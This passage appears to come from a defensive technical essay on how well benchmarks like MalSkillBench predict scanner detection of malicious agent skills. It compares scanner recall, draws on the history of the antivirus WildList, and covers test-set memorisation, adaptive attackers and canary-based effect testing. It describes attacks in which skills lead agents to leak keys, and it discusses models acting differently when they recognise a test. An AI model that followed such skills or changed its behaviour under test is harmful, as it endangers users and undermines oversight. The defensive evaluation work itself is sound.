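*R* = (1 − *q*)*R*(known) + *qR*(new)

Sentry's scanner in full mode has 98.4% recall on MalSkillBench. If one in five future attacks is of a new type, the scanner's recall on future attacks could be anywhere from 79% to 99%, and the benchmark can't narrow that range. At least one known type is already missing from it. *MaliciousSkillBench* cites research on skills that are safe individually but harmful in combination, and none of the 108 cells in Guo and colleagues' matrix covers these, because each sample is a single skill.

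The formula also treats recall on each type as fixed, which it may not be. VirusTotal caught 99.3% of the malware-delivery samples found in the wild but 73.3% of those in the full benchmark, which adds 220 generated samples of that type. If we ignore the 27 samples from other tools' test suites, these figures imply that it caught about 1% of the generated ones. VirusTotal evidently recognises particular malware rather than malware delivery in general.

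VirusTotal could do much better on new malware from real attackers than it did on the generated skills, which may not have led to any real malware for its antivirus engines to recognise. But the 99.3% may overstate its recall. Guo and colleagues started their collection from skills named in public reports, so antivirus companies had probably had time to add the malware to their products. VirusTotal's recall on the first day of ClawHavoc could have been a lot lower.

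### Rankings that change with the sample

The next table separates MalSkillBench's wild samples from its other malicious skills. The middle column and Sentry's figure for wild samples are calculated from Guo and colleagues' published results.

| Scanner | Recall on wild samples | Recall on the other 3,241 | Recall on the full set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, full | 92–96% | about 99% | 98.4% |
| Cisco, with a model | 98.2% | 92% | 92.7% |
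| AI-Infra-Guard | 74.0% | 89% | 86.6% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 77.2% | 18% | 28.7% |
| VirusTotal | 87.9% | 7% | 21.6% |

VirusTotal's recall ranks ninth among the 12 scanner configurations on the full set, 65 points behind AI-Infra-Guard's, but it is 14 points ahead of AI-Infra-Guard's on the wild samples. Guo and colleagues explain that VirusTotal checks for delivered malware and Snyk for suspicious dependencies, and that most wild samples contain these.

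The paper also states that Cisco's scanner and VirusTotal lead on the wild samples, but its results for each behaviour contradict this. Sentry's full mode caught 97% of the wild samples that deliver malware and over 80% of those showing each of the other three behaviours, so its recall on wild samples must be at least 92%. VirusTotal is therefore third at best.

Their explanation for AI-Infra-Guard's lower result is also doubtful. They suggest that its model has little to reason about when a skill found in the wild is only a short file with a fake package name. But ClawHavoc's skills came with hundreds of lines of documentation, which may have been convincing enough for the model to judge them safe.

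A team can sometimes choose between scanners without knowing what share of attacks will resemble each part of the benchmark. Sentry and Cisco (with a model) have higher recall than AI-Infra-Guard on both parts, and therefore on any mixture of the two, although they also raise more false alarms. VirusTotal has higher recall than AI-Infra-Guard only if at least 86% of attacks resemble the wild samples and the rest resemble the other samples.

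That condition has some basis, since fake prerequisites made up 86% of the wild samples. A company that worries mainly about another ClawHavoc could reasonably give the wild results more weight. It would be assuming that attackers will keep using the same method and that the antivirus engines already detect the malware.

### Samples built from older attacks

Generated samples cover types of attack that are rare in the wild, but whoever generates them needs a source of ideas. Guo and colleagues drew on malicious PyPI packages, even for some attacks written as instructions, and on prompt injections that people had mostly written for chatbots rather than agents with skills.

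A scanner's recall on these samples therefore mostly measures how well it recognises familiar attacks in a new format. Guo and colleagues checked their list of behaviours for widespread omissions, but only against the same collections and their own wild samples, so the list would also omit any attack absent from all of those sources.

The best counterargument is that attackers also reuse old ideas. Guo and colleagues found skills in the wild with routines for data theft and persistence that closely resembled those in malicious packages. They compare the fake prerequisite to a phishing email that tells an employee to install an urgent update.

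This makes older malware a good guide to what most attackers will try in the near future, but a poor guide to attacks that exploit what is new about agents. Such attacks made up fewer than 2% of the samples found in the wild, but attackers had only had a few months to invent them, and the share could grow.

Constructed samples can also be too easy to detect, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge of their own, so a low score on such a set is more informative than a high one.

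### The antivirus industry's dispute over the WildList

Antivirus companies had a similar argument about the WildList, a list of viruses known to be infecting real users. According to *The WildList*, a critique of the list, Joe Wells started it after noticing that only a small percentage of the thousands of known viruses seemed to be spreading. Landesman (2007), in *The wild WildList*, recounts that the list's founders in 1993 wanted to cut through marketing hype by identifying the threats that antivirus products needed to detect. The sample collection behind the list became the industry's standard test.

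By 2007 the WildList no longer matched what attackers were doing. It accepted only malware that spread by itself, such as viruses and worms. *The WildList is Dead, Long Live the WildList!* (Marx and Dessmann, 2007) cites figures from Panda Software that 83% of new malware in the first half of that year were trojans, which don't spread by themselves, and only 8% were worms. A product could therefore get a perfect score on types of attack that have small shares in the formula.

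The list was also small. It had gained an average of 13 samples a month since 1995, while Marx and Dessmann's testing company was receiving about 225,000 new malicious files a month. Each edition described malware from 40 to 70 days earlier. Most of the people who reported malware to the list worked for antivirus companies, and Marx and Dessmann speculate that these reporters may have avoided submitting samples their own products missed. A company that builds its test suite from published reports about skills faces a similar but milder delay.

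At a workshop in Reykjavik that year, researchers and testers agreed almost unanimously that the WildList was no longer useful for measuring how well a product protects its users. Abrams (2007), in *AV industry comments on anti-malware testing*, reports that Myles Jordan of Microsoft said the industry clung to the list because the tests were easy to pass. John Hawes of Virus Bulletin, a magazine that certified antivirus products, asked why some products then failed in every review.

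His question is the best defence of testing against known attacks. A product that misses malware everyone has known about for months has a real fault, whatever else it can catch. Seltzer (2008), in *The Anti-Malware Certification Problem*, recalls the widespread derision when Microsoft's OneCare failed a WildList test in 2007. OneCare's failure was much more informative than its rivals' passes.

Not every failure meant poor detection, though. AV-Comparatives points out that a false alarm could also fail a product, that some samples were very old, and that some vendors probably never received the collection. A team whose scanner suddenly misses an old test skill should check the test first, then look for a recent change to the scanner's rules, model or settings.

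Old attacks also come back. Marx and Dessmann found that the most active email threats on Microsoft's list were mostly well-known worms, some several years old. Although they criticized the WildList, they wanted such worms to stay on it so that every product would still be tested against them. Malicious skills may follow the same pattern. Unit 42 saw an account reuse ClawHavoc's fake prerequisite more than three months after the campaign became public. A company should therefore treat any miss in its regression tests as urgent, even though passing them is only weak evidence about new attacks.

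### Learning the test set

Anyone can download MalSkillBench, and the public release of *MaliciousSkillBench* includes the exact text of 9,735 of its 9,740 skills. A scanner's maker could write a rule for each published sample, as vendors did with Spycar. The samples could also have been in the training data of a scanner's language model. Either would raise the score without making the scanner better at detecting new attacks.

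*The (testing) world turned upside down* (2017) mentions a criticism that tests using shared collections of known malware favour the traditional antivirus companies that gather and verify those collections. Tests of skill scanners have a similar problem when the same company publishes both the scanner and the benchmark.

A better score on familiar samples does not prove that a scanner memorised them. SkillFortify scored lower when its own related test set was left out and only unfamiliar sources remained, but *MaliciousSkillBench* warns that this is not evidence of memorisation. The developers may have had the same kinds of attack in mind when they made the scanner and the samples.

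The usual remedy is to withhold some samples. Truong-Le and colleagues divided 700 skills into 560 for development and 140 for the final test, keeping identical copies of a skill in the same set. They chose every alert threshold on the development set and did not change it afterward. Cisco's default scanner had a recall of 95% in development and 91% in the final test, so tuning the threshold had inflated the development figure only slightly, if at all.

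But both parts came from the same three collections, so the withheld skills weren't very unfamiliar. *MaliciousSkillBench* gives a better idea of how much this matters, because its researchers withheld skills in three ways when they tested their classifier of words. The table gives its macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for malicious and benign skills:

| Skills withheld from training | Macro-F1 |
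|---|---|
| A random selection | 93.2% |
| A selection with no malicious skill closely resembling one used in training | 91.6% |
| Three whole sources | 66.5% |

Removing the close relatives made little difference, but withholding whole sources made a large one, mainly because of the false alarms described earlier. The classifier's high recall on those sources overstates how well it recognizes new attacks, since a scanner that tends to flag anything unfamiliar will catch most unfamiliar attacks.

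A team should therefore get its withheld test skills from someone who neither built the rest of the suite nor configured the controls. Suppose a scanner catches 57 of 60 published samples but only 42 of 60 new ones with the same mix of attack types. The gap is 25 percentage points, and a true gap of about 12 to 38 points is plausible. The scanner's makers may have already known the published samples, or the new ones may be harder. In either case, the team should plan for a detection rate of 70% rather than 95%.

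Withheld test skills don't stay secret for long. VirusTotal shares submitted files with the security community, so a team that uploads a withheld skill has effectively published it. If a scanner uses an outside provider's model, that provider also receives the text of every skill the scanner sends. The team should replace part of the withheld set after each round of testing and move the used skills to its regression tests, where secrecy matters much less.

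If rotation brings in a harder batch, recall will fall even though the scanner hasn't changed. Running the old batch again at the same time helps to distinguish a worse scanner from a harder test. With both precautions, memorisation is manageable, but the withheld samples are still limited to attacks that their writers can imagine.

### When a model recognises the test

A model may behave differently if it detects that someone is testing it. Tests often contain many clues, such as a home folder containing only invoices and a credentials file, a company with an obviously invented name, or a sandbox where nobody objects to a command. A model-based scanner could likewise learn that a certain style of fake key appears only in test skills.

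There is little direct evidence of how often this happens with skills. In Truong-Le and colleagues' sandbox, the agent didn't need to guess, because its instructions were to treat all the skill's files as untrusted and to use harmless dummy inputs. Its caution there doesn't show how it would treat a skill that an employee had installed and asked it to use.

The direction of the error is hard to predict. An agent that suspects a test might refuse an attack it would otherwise have carried out, which makes the deployment look safer than it is. It might also go ahead because it believes nothing real is at stake, so the team can't correct for the error by assuming the true leak rate is higher than the measured one.

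The obvious answer is to make the test environment more realistic. A team can run the same test skills in a bare container and in a faithful copy of the deployment. If the agent leaks the canary in two of 20 runs in the container and 12 of 20 in the copy, the container is clearly a poor substitute for the deployment. The difference might not come from the agent recognizing the test, since the copy also gives it more tools, but the team knows to trust the result from the copy.

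Test recognition affects models and people much more than other controls. A firewall with a fixed list of permitted domains drops connections to any other domain, whether or not they are part of a test. Test recognition is therefore a good reason to doubt a low leak rate that depends on the agent's judgement, but a much weaker one if the rate depends on the firewall.

### Attackers who adapt

Attackers can learn what a scanner blocks by submitting skills to it, especially if the scanner is public. Independent researchers have got malicious skills past widely used scanners. Truong-Le and colleagues didn't test their system against attackers who adapt to it, and they caution that their results do not measure its worst-case performance.

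In the formula, adaptation changes the shares. Suppose that a control catches 95% of fake prerequisites and 20% of thefts by written instruction, and that 80% of attacks are of the first type. Its overall recall is

0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 80%

If half of the attackers who use fake prerequisites switch to written instructions, the shares become 40% and 60%:

0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.20 = 50%

The control's recall on each type is unchanged, but it now misses half of all attacks instead of a fifth. If every attacker switches, its recall falls to 20%. A team that expects a determined attacker should therefore give more weight to a control's lowest recall than to its average.

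The lowest recall across all attack types can be too pessimistic, because some of those attacks may not serve the attacker's goal. AI-Infra-Guard misses most content manipulation, but inserting false statements into an agent's answers is of little use to a thief who wants SSH keys. The relevant figure for that thief is the lowest recall among attacks that would obtain the keys.

Many attackers also won't bother to adapt. Those who publish hundreds of copies of one template are looking for easy victims, and they can ignore a well-protected company while enough others remain unprotected. Blocking the known template is well worth doing against them, but it is much less reassuring when somebody has singled out the company, or once most companies block the template and attackers have to find another method. Attackers may also publish a clean skill and change it after approval, as the Paperclip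 attacker did.

A good test result becomes less informative over time, even if the company changes nothing. The team should repeat the test after its own updates and whenever someone reports a new kind of attack.

### Testing effects instead of appearance

The most promising way to address all these limits is to test for effects. Scanner trials measure whether a control recognises what an attack looks like, while effect tests check whether the harm occurred, such as whether canary data left the machine, the agent's memory changed, or the user's files are missing. Effect tests can detect a theft however the attacker describes it, because the stolen data still has to leave the machine.

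Chen and colleagues used both kinds of test. Their scanner's detection rate ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the type of attack, so each new type would need its own measurement. To find out whether an agent had leaked data, they only had to look for the canary. The same check detected leaks caused by plain commands, encoded code, hidden data and written instructions, and would have worked as well for a type of theft nobody had thought of.

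A harmless skill called research-lookup shows how the two kinds of evidence can conflict. Its documentation included a command that downloads and runs the vendor's installation script, and its code sent an API key to the service the key was for. Truong-Le and colleagues' system gave the sandbox record a risk score of 27.5, below its threshold of 35, but its final verdict was "malware" with a score of 92. The suspicious appearance had outweighed the lack of observed harm. (The sandbox record was not conclusive either, because the agent had orders to skip anything unsafe.)

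The antivirus industry moved in a similar direction. The conference paper *Call of the WildList* considers the list's future as part of a debate between static testing, in which products scan stored files, and dynamic testing, in which the malware runs. Abrams reports that Symantec had already argued at the Reykjavik workshop for testing whole security products instead of their separate parts.

Tests of effects detect only the kinds of harm the tester decided in advance to look for. A canary, for example, reveals theft but not a deleted folder or a biased summary. The harm also has to occur during the test, so a clean run can't rule out a skill that waits for a later date or a particular input.

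If a firewall stops 20 canaries that all travelled by the same route, the team has learned about only that route. The team can learn more by extending the network check described earlier to every kind of outgoing connection the machine supports. If only connections to three permitted domains succeed, any skill that steals data over the network has to use one of those three, no matter how the attacker writes it.

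This conclusion holds even if the next attack doesn't resemble the last one, provided that the tester tried every route, the firewall has no exploitable flaw, and nobody changes the settings afterwards. It doesn't cover the three permitted domains, so the team should next test whether an outsider could receive data through any of them. An outsider probably could if one belongs to a messaging service such as Telegram.
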